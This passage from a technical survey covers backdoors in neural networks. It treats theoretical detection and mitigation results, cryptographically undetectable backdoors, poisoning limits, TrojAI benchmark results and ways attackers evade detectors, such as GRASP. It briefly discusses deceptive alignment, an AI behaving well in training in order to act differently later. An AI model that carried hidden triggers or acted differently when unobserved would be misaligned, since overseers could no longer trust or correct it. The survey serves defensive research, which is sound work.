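The order of the steps matters. Suppose the class contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker knew x\* before choosing f, they could choose an f that is 1 only at x\*, and an f\* that is 1 only at some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f\*, they would see a function with a single 1 in a random place and an unrelated input, and could only guess. The attacker would in effect have removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one. When x\* is drawn at random after the attacker has chosen f, the only permitted f\* is almost always the function that is 1 at x\*. The defender can then flag every input with output 1 and will rarely be wrong.

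The game also fits only some attacks, because the trigger is drawn at random. An attacker who stamps white squares on digits chooses the trigger, and ordinary digits almost never contain such a square. The game is closer to a case where an attacker must get one particular customer's application misclassified but cannot choose the customer.

### Retraining and voting

Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class is. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension d of a class is the largest number of inputs for which its functions can produce every possible combination of labels. Rules of the form "1 if x is greater than c", for instance, have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single number either label but can't give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

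Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε = o(1/d), meaning that dε tends to zero. More precisely, some defender always wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and some attacker can always hold the defender to the larger of ½ and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2.

Defence is hopeless when ε is large. Suppose the class can label d equally likely inputs in every possible way. The attacker gives them random labels and then flips the label of x\*, which is allowed if ε is at least 1/d. The labels are just as random after the flip as before, so the defender can learn nothing from them.

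If ε is small enough, the defender can win by retraining. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function they received, trains a learner on them and uses it to predict the label of the suspect input. They repeat this many times with fresh examples and flag the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's output.

With m − 1 examples, the best learner mispredicts a random input with probability at most d/m, so if the function is clean, the majority is wrong with probability at most 2d/m. If the function is f\*, at most a fifth of the training sets, on average, contain an input on which f\* and f differ. In the other training sets, f would have given the same labels, so the learner predicts f(x\*), which is not what f\* outputs. With enough repetitions, the majority is wrong with probability at most about 4d/m. Overall, the defender wins with probability about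 1 − 3d/m, which is more than 1 − 15dε because m is slightly more than 1/(5ε).

The vote limits the influence of bad examples, much as in partition and vote. But the learner's error rate is an average over random inputs, so the proof works only if x\* is random. An attacker who could choose x\* would pick an input that the learner gets wrong.

### What this means for a million weights

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) shows that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and L layers can be as high as a constant times WL·log(W/L), and is never more than a constant times WL·log W. The paper constructs an architecture with 8 layers and a million weights whose VC dimension is at least 9.8 million. With this architecture, no defender can be sure of 99% confidence unless ε is below about 2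 × 10⁻⁹. By the paper's upper bound, the architecture's VC dimension is at most about 180 million, so the vote is certain to reach 99% once ε is below about 3 × 10⁻¹².

Unlike in held-out testing, rare backdoors are therefore easier to catch than common ones in this game. The white square, with an estimated probability of 10⁻¹², would be rare enough, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because the attacker chose it.

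Nobody could run the defence in this form. At ε = 3 × 10⁻¹², each of roughly 900 votes would need almost 70 billion labelled inputs, and the learner in the proof takes exponential time. However, ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that VC bounds for neural networks are notoriously weak, and that the defence improves if learning works better than the bounds suggest.

Suppose a network retrained on 50,000 images labelled by the original f disagrees with f on 5% of ordinary images, and f\* differs from f with probability at most 10⁻⁷. The chance that the 50,000 images include one on which f and f\* differ is then at most 0.5%, so a single retrained network would catch about 95% of random triggers. It would also flag 5% of ordinary images.

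ARC studies the game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. ARC doubts that retraining would help in that case, because the trigger would not be random and a new model trained in a similar way might learn the same behaviour.

### Detection in polynomial time

A practical defender needs a fast method. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function in a class from random labelled examples, it can replace the slow learner in the vote. Efficient learnability in the standard PAC sense therefore implies efficient defence.

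The converse is false, at least in a model where every program can query a shared random function. A class of 2ⁿ functions with random labels is a counterexample. No fast algorithm can learn the class, but any two of its functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f\* close enough to f, and the defender wins by accepting everything.

For programs in general, Christiano and colleagues prove that fast detection is impossible, assuming that one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist. Such an obfuscator rewrites programs so that if two programs have the same size and identical behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart.

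In the proof, f is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for every input. After seeing x\*, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" key, which gives the right bit for every other input but reveals nothing about the bit for x\*. The attacker then writes the wrong bit for x\* into the program and obfuscates it again.

If the attacker had written the right bit, the program would behave exactly like f, and the obfuscation would hide the change. The wrong bit looks no different, because both bits are equally plausible without the original key. So a fast defender can do essentially no better than guess, even though f and f\* differ on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

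The theorem is about Boolean circuits of size polynomial in n, built from AND, OR and NOT gates. ReLU networks can simulate these circuits. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b" when a and b are each 0 or 1. A fast detector for all polynomial-size ReLU networks would therefore also work for these circuits, so no such detector exists under the same assumptions.

This is a worst-case result, and even the "honest" network is an obfuscated program, as in the obfuscation-based construction of Kalavasis and colleagues. The proof also requires deep circuits. Whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable is an open question.

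### A fast check for decision trees

A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues show that if all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how deep the suspect input's leaf is.

A random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. For a tree with at most s leaves, the defender flags an input if its leaf has probability δ/s or less. False alarms are rare because these leaves together receive at most a fraction δ of random inputs. With 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.01, the defender flags inputs that reach a leaf at depth 17 or more.

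The check catches triggers because f and f\* disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as x\*, one in each tree. If these leaves are at depths j and k, such inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺ᵏ⁾ of the total, and the rules require this share to be at most ε. Because x\* is random, the leaf in f is probably shallow, so the leaf in f\* must be deep. For the example above, the proof requires ε to be below δ²/s², which is 10⁻¹⁰.

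This takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no retraining. The argument doesn't carry over to ReLU networks, where the natural counterpart of a leaf is a linear region. A tree with s leaves has only s regions, but a network can have exponentially many, so nearly all ordinary inputs may also lie in tiny regions.

Looking for unusual activity in individual neurons may not work either. Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula that agrees with a simple clean formula on every input except the trigger. On random inputs, each of its gates receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so no single gate does anything rare on the trigger.

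### Working around the corrupted answer

A defender can also leave the backdoor in place and avoid relying on the answers it corrupts. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a 1980s technique called random self-reduction, which extracts correct answers from a program that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a calculator gives wrong sums for a few pairs of numbers. To add x and y, we can pick a random number r and ask for the sum of x + r and y − r instead. Whoever corrupted the calculator could not know r in advance. If we repeat this with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right.

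The same approach works when the correct output is a linear function of the input. Suppose that the correct function is h(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 1, though the defender doesn't know this. The attacker has corrupted the model at x\* = (0.2, 0.4), so that it outputs 5 instead of 1.8. The defender draws a random line through x\* and queries the model at two other points on it, say (0.4, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6). The outputs are 2.3 and 2.8. The points are one and two equal steps away from x\*, so extending the line back gives

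2 × 2.3 − 2.8 = 1.8.

The defender doesn't use the corrupted output. They repeat the process with other lines and take the median, in case the attacker has also corrupted some of the other points.

The difficult part is choosing the points. If each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary input, an attacker can corrupt many of the queries only by making the model wrong on many ordinary inputs, which a held-out test would reveal. Suppose the inputs are uniform in an n-dimensional unit ball and x\* is at its centre. Choosing points evenly along a radius would put half of them within half the radius, a region that holds only 2⁻ⁿ of the ball's volume. An attacker could corrupt that whole region without noticeably lowering the accuracy. The right method is to choose each point's distance r from x\* with density nrⁿ⁻¹, which puts nearly all the points close to the surface.

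The two points are then usually close together compared with their distance from x\*, so small errors grow when the defender extends the line. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues guarantee an answer within δ of the correct linear function if the model is within δ/(20n) of the correct labels on most inputs. With 784 input variables (n = 784), the model's error on those inputs has to be almost 16,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the answer. However, the defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

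If the noise in the true labels is harmless and the defender has some correctly labelled data, a second method reduces the growth in error from order n to order n^0.9. It also makes the answer right on average, so the attacker can't push it consistently in one direction.

For polynomials of degree k, the defender uses k + 1 points on each line, and errors grow by a factor of order (nk²)ᵏ. With 784 inputs and degree 2, this factor is about ten million, ignoring constants.

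### Building a clean model

The line method is an example of local mitigation, which gives a safe answer for one input at a time. Global mitigation produces a complete new model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do this for functions of inputs that are each −1 or 1. Every such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs. For example,

0.5 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₁x₂

is −1 if both inputs are −1, and 1 otherwise.

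Suppose every nonzero weight in the correct function has size at least τ. Changing a few of a model's outputs changes each weight only slightly, so the terms with large weights in the suspect model are the same as those in the correct function. A known algorithm finds these terms by querying the model. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights from fresh labelled data, which leaves the attacker with almost no influence on the result.

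In the example τ is 0.5, so the theorem requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most (0.5/12)², or 0.17%, of inputs. The method also covers shallow decision trees. It takes polynomial time for trees whose depth is the logarithm of the number of inputs, whereas researchers conjecture that learning such trees from random examples alone takes longer.

Both kinds of mitigation guarantee that the defender gets nearly the same answer whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplied, but not that the answer is the true label for every input. The defender can check the model's accuracy on held-out data, so the only thing they have to assume is the structure of the correct labels.

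That is still a strong assumption. If the correct labels follow no pattern, querying the model is no more useful than collecting fresh examples, and the defender might as well train a new model. Even a ReLU function has too little structure for the line method. In the two-neuron network, y is 0.2 at (0.1, 0) and 1.4 at (0.7, 0). Extending the line through these values to (−0.5, 0) gives −1, but the true output there is 0 because both neurons are inactive.

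No theorem provides suitable structure for photographs. Vafa lists as open questions what structure mitigation requires and whether natural language has anything like it.

### Smoothing needs a limit on the trigger

In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues use randomized smoothing to remove backdoors without detecting them. They average the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input instead of taking a vote. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the input by an l2 distance D changes this average by at most 3.85D/σ, whatever the attacker has done to the model.

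Accuracy, unlike stability, depends on the correct function. If the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and the correct output changes by at most L per unit of distance, averaging adds at most 2Lσ√n to the mean error. A defender who isn't sure these conditions hold can measure the averaged model's accuracy directly.

To choose σ, the defender has to know how large the trigger can be. To cover the white square on a digit, the smoothing formula for classifiers requires a σ of about 1.3, more than the difference between black and white, even if 99% of the noisy copies get the same label. An attacker who knows σ can also use a larger trigger.

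Alternatively, the attacker can corrupt the model on the whole neighbourhood of one input. The model then gives the wrong answer on all the noisy copies of that input, so averaging its answers doesn't help. In high dimensions such a neighbourhood contains almost no ordinary inputs, so the model's accuracy hardly changes. The line method avoids this because its queries are distributed like ordinary inputs.

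### Poisoning can install only what training can learn

An attacker who only poisons data has less freedom than one who writes the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers the trigger rule, which determines whether an input is a trigger. If a rule accepts countless inputs, the attacker can make a new trigger each time the defender blocks an old one, so the defender needs to find the rule itself, which could be impossible for a rule like the signature check.

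Kaneko proves that if no efficient algorithm can learn a trigger rule, no efficient attack can install it by poisoning labels. Suppose the rule affects training only through the labels. Training then takes labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers and produces a model whose behaviour shows which new inputs are triggers, so training is a learning algorithm for the rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same algorithm and recover the rule just as accurately.

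The proof is simple, but it rules out a large family of attacks. It doesn't cover backdoors that enter through the weights or the random numbers, as the known cryptographic ones do, or poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret. It also assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work.

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of examples. Two of the five rules apply to lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the other three come from published attacks on text. The table shows how accurately each side's model separated new triggers from non-triggers when the attacker used 10,000 triggers (guessing would score 50%).

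| Trigger rule | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is at least 512 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A sum with 16 secret weights has a remainder of at least 512 after division by 1,024 | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the secret weighted sum, the attacker's models classified 82 to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, because they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. The test used only 16 numbers, so it shows that ordinary training can't find the rule, but it doesn't show that every fast algorithm would fail.

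In another test, the trigger was the presence of up to ten chosen strings in the same text. When the defender had correct labels, it needed about as many examples as the attacker to reach 95% accuracy. When it had to find likely triggers with an existing search method, it needed the same number for one or two strings and usually about three times as many for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs did not reach 95% even with 10,000 examples.

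The main obstacle is therefore getting labelled triggers. Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has them, but a buyer who has just downloaded a network doesn't. Reconstructing the rule also differs from detecting a backdoor, since anyone with a collection of working triggers already knows that the backdoor exists.

### Who chooses what

The table compares the conditions under which each defence works.

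| Defence | What the defender gets | Limit on the attacker | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and voting | A warning about a triggered input | Random trigger, ε far below 1/d | A fast learner, or unlimited time |
| Leaf depth | A warning about a triggered input | Random trigger, very small ε | A decision tree with uniform inputs |
| Lines through the input | A safe answer for one input | Model is precise on most inputs | Correct labels are nearly linear or polynomial, inputs uniform |
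| Finding the large terms | A clean model | Model is wrong on very few inputs | Correct labels have only large terms, inputs uniform, some labelled data |
| Smoothing | A stable answer | Trigger much smaller than the noise | Correct output changes slowly |
| Relearning the rule | A copy of the trigger rule | Rule enters only through poisoned labels | As many labelled examples as the attacker used |

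Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that their assumptions are nearly the reverse of those in the detection game. In the game, the attacker chooses the input distribution and the original function, but the trigger is drawn at random. In their setting, nature determines the inputs and correct labels, and the attacker may choose any input to corrupt. Their setting is closer to the white-square problem, but the theorem would apply to digit images only if somebody found suitable structure in the images' labels.

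## Measured performance of backdoor detectors without guarantees

Most methods for finding or removing backdoors have no formal guarantee. Their designers test them on networks with known backdoors and count how often the methods succeed. These methods can handle networks and triggers far beyond the reach of any verifier, including object detectors and language models with billions of parameters.

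The largest test so far is TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. ("Trojan" is another name for a backdoor.) Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report its results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly all of the detectors either search for a trigger or look for patterns in the weights that suggest a backdoor.

### Searching for a trigger

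Neural Cleanse, from 2019, is the standard example of the first kind. For each label, it looks for the smallest stamp that sends a set of clean images to that label. The stamp has a pattern p and a mask m, whose entries run from 0 (keep the pixel) to 1 (replace it), so the stamped image is

(1 − m) · x + m · p.

Gradient descent adjusts m and p to make the network assign the label to as many images as possible while keeping the sum of the mask's entries small. Making the network classify every digit as a 3 normally requires changing many pixels. But if the network has the white-square backdoor, changing nine pixels is enough to make it classify any digit as a 0.

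Suppose the masks for the ten labels have sizes 9, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 90, 90, 95 and 100. Their median is 82.5, and their median distance from it is 7.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives about 11.1. It flags a label if its mask is more than twice this amount below the median. The mask of size 9 is 6.6 times this amount below, so its label is flagged.

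Unlike Pham and Sun's verifier, gradient descent can't prove that no such stamp exists, because it may get stuck before finding one.

The search also takes a long time if there are many labels. K-Arm, from one of the TrojAI teams, reduces scanning time by 62 to 99% by concentrating on the labels whose stamps are small or shrinking quickly. For object detectors, older scanners took 50 hours per network on average, 300 times the limit in one TrojAI round. A newer method, ODSCAN, takes a few hundred seconds.

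### Classifying networks by their weights

Weight analysis computes summary statistics for each layer, such as the mean, extremes and singular values of the weights, without running the suspect network. An ordinary classifier then learns to tell clean networks from backdoored ones, using many labelled examples of both.

One such pattern is that the weights leading to a backdoor's target label tend to have an unusually large sum. Because of the ReLU, the values in the last hidden layer are never negative, so positive weights leading to a label can only raise its output. A backdoor has to raise the target label's output enough to make the network choose that label on all kinds of images.

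The usual score for a detector is the AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

Reordering a network's neurons moves its weights around without changing the function it computes, which can make weight analysis less accurate. Sorting each layer's weights by size removes this problem. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, and from 0.71 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

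### The TrojAI rounds

The TrojAI organisers trained 19,264 networks for rounds held between 2020 and 2024, and put backdoors in about half. The networks included image classifiers, object detectors, text classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each round, teams received some labelled networks to learn from and submitted a program, which NIST ran on networks the teams never saw. Later rounds supplied fewer examples, sometimes just one clean network and one with a backdoor.

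In the first four rounds, all on image classifiers, the best trigger searches had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93. The table shows the best AUCs in five later rounds, using Reese and colleagues' grouping of the methods.

| Networks | Weight analysis | Trigger search |
|---|---|---|
| Road-sign classifiers, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
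| Malware detectors, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malware detectors, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The object detectors of 2022 used only two architectures and one data set, while those of 2023 were more varied. A simple linear classifier of network weights scored 0.96 on the 2022 networks but at most 0.56 on the 2023 networks. Trigger search performed almost as well on the 2023 networks as on the 2022 ones.

Weight analysis also works much better if all the networks started as copies of one public network, because the detector can then examine what further training changed. It works less well on large networks than on small ones, probably because a backdoor can spread over many tiny changes.

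Four teams had a perfect AUC on language models, but that round had only 12 test networks, and its triggers were fixed phrases. Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them.

### Networks unlike the training examples

The organisers also tested detectors from three of the image-classification rounds on networks from all three. One team's third-round programs did well on that round but poorly on the second and fourth. Several of another team's third-round programs still worked on the second round, but none did well on the fourth. That team's fourth-round programs did well on the second round and reasonably on the third, so experience with more kinds of network seems to have helped.

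Some detectors transfer better. One examines how strongly each part of a game-playing agent's view affects its decisions. The detector's AUC was 0.99 in one game environment and, without adjustment, 0.98 in a new one.

Weaker backdoors can also make detectors less accurate. The official language-model round included only backdoored networks in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers tested the four best detectors, all with an AUC of 1.00, on networks whose triggers fell short of this threshold. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. On question-answering networks, by contrast, weaker backdoors lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05.

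### Pruning and fine-tuning

Deleting a ReLU neuron that outputs 0 on every clean image doesn't change the network's output on any of those images. If the backdoor relies on such neurons, deleting them disables it. Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, removes the neurons that are least active on clean images and then briefly trains the network further on clean data. The method fails if the backdoor uses neurons that the network also needs to classify clean images.

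TrojAI scored removal by a number called fidelity:

(fall in attack success rate ÷ original attack success rate) × (new accuracy ÷ original accuracy).

For a clean network, the first factor counts as 1. The table shows results for road-sign classifiers. The fidelity scores imply that attack success and clean accuracy were both close to 100% beforehand.

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy, backdoored networks | Accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
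|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting neuron activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Returning every network unchanged would score 0 on the backdoored networks and 1 on the clean ones, or about 0.5 overall if there were equal numbers of each. Pruning was therefore hardly better than doing nothing, and it ruined many clean networks. The best method learned its corrections from 288 similar networks, half of them backdoored. It leaves the backdoor in the weights and has to correct the network's activity at every prediction.

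Removing a backdoor can work well once a search has recovered its trigger. With triggers from DBS, a search method for text classifiers, a TrojAI team reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. FeatureRE, which searches for triggers in a network's hidden layers as well as its inputs, reduced the rate to 0.26% on image classifiers.

Language models were much harder. On the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the attacks still succeeded 66% of the time on average. They conclude that complete removal is an unsolved scientific problem, and that a defender can't be certain a treated network is clean.

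Newer methods try to locate the backdoor more precisely. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) move the search to the last hidden layer. If hᵢ holds that layer's values for clean image i, and wⱼ the weights leading from it to label j, they look for the shortest vector s that satisfies

(wₖ − wⱼ) · (hᵢ + s) ≥ 0

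for every image i and every other label j (leaving out the biases). Adding this s gives all the images label k. The conditions are linear, so a solver can find the exact minimum, whereas Neural Cleanse may get stuck. An unusually short s marks k as the likely target label. They then train the network to keep its correct answers when s is added.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, s, the estimate of the change a trigger causes, closely resembled the change caused by the real trigger. Across three image data sets, the method suppressed backdoors better than earlier defences while keeping clean accuracy high. But because s is only an estimate, the exact solution does not prove that the backdoor has been removed.

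*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths with Application to Intrusion Detection* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the linear regions of a ReLU network. For any one input x, the value before the final activation is a constant plus a sum of terms βⱼxⱼ, so βⱼxⱼ measures how much feature j contributes. Inputs with the same trigger form a cluster because the trigger's features make similar contributions in each. A person then inspects the features that make the cluster unusual.

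The experiment used a network with about 10,500 weights that recognises malicious internet traffic. The trigger was a particular value in the traffic's time-to-live field. Deleting the first-layer weights that carried the trigger's effect removed the backdoor without harming normal performance. However, the defender needs data that contains the trigger. In this experiment 1% of the records was enough, but a buyer who receives only the weights has no such data.

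### Backdoors and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a strong natural feature. Suppose a set of scanned digits includes 500 zeros with a white square in the corner. An attacker may have stamped them in a clean-label attack, or they may have come from an office whose scanner leaves a white mark and which happened to send only zeros. The data and the trained network would be the same in both cases, so no test of the data or the weights can reveal which explanation is true.

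Every detector therefore relies on an assumption about backdoors. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, and weight analysis relies on new backdoors resembling the examples. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is strong if adding one more training example with it greatly improves the model's performance on other examples that have it. Their detection algorithm has theoretical guarantees under this assumption. An attacker could try to evade it by choosing a trigger weaker than some natural feature.

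In practice, too, planted triggers can be hard to distinguish from natural ones. Ordinary object detectors have patches that fool them more than half the time, while ODSCAN's reconstructions of planted triggers often succeed only 50 to 70% of the time. Another TrojAI method, Ex-Ray, treats a suspected trigger as natural if it changes the same neurons that distinguish the two classes. This reduces false alarms, but a planted trigger that imitates the target class might also pass as natural.

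Hughes, Xing and colleagues make a similar argument about language models. A model that answers in Spanish whenever a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a harmless backdoor, so they conclude that a defender has to know which harmful behaviour to look for. Even when the behaviour was known, a standard prompt search and their own variant of it found other ways to make backdoored models comply with harmful requests but never recovered the planted trigger. A method that also used second derivatives recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

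### From test scores to real attackers

About half of TrojAI's networks had backdoors, surely a far higher share than among the networks people download. Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored networks and 10% of clean ones. Nine out of ten of its warnings are correct when half the networks have backdoors, but fewer than one in a hundred are correct when only one network in a thousand has one.

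The organisers built the test networks before the teams submitted their detectors, so the scores measure performance against the attacks in the test set, but not against an attacker who studies the detector first. One TrojAI team showed how much this can matter with GRASP, an addition to existing attacks that changes how the network behaves near triggered inputs. Gradient-based searches then no longer find the trigger, but the backdoor still works.

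Attackers can adapt to weight analysis too. TrojAI's example networks are public, so an attacker can train a similar detector and adjust a backdoored network until it passes. A defender can add such networks to the next benchmark, but the attacker can then adapt again. If the assumptions behind the cryptographic constructions hold, no efficient detector works against them, whatever its benchmark score.
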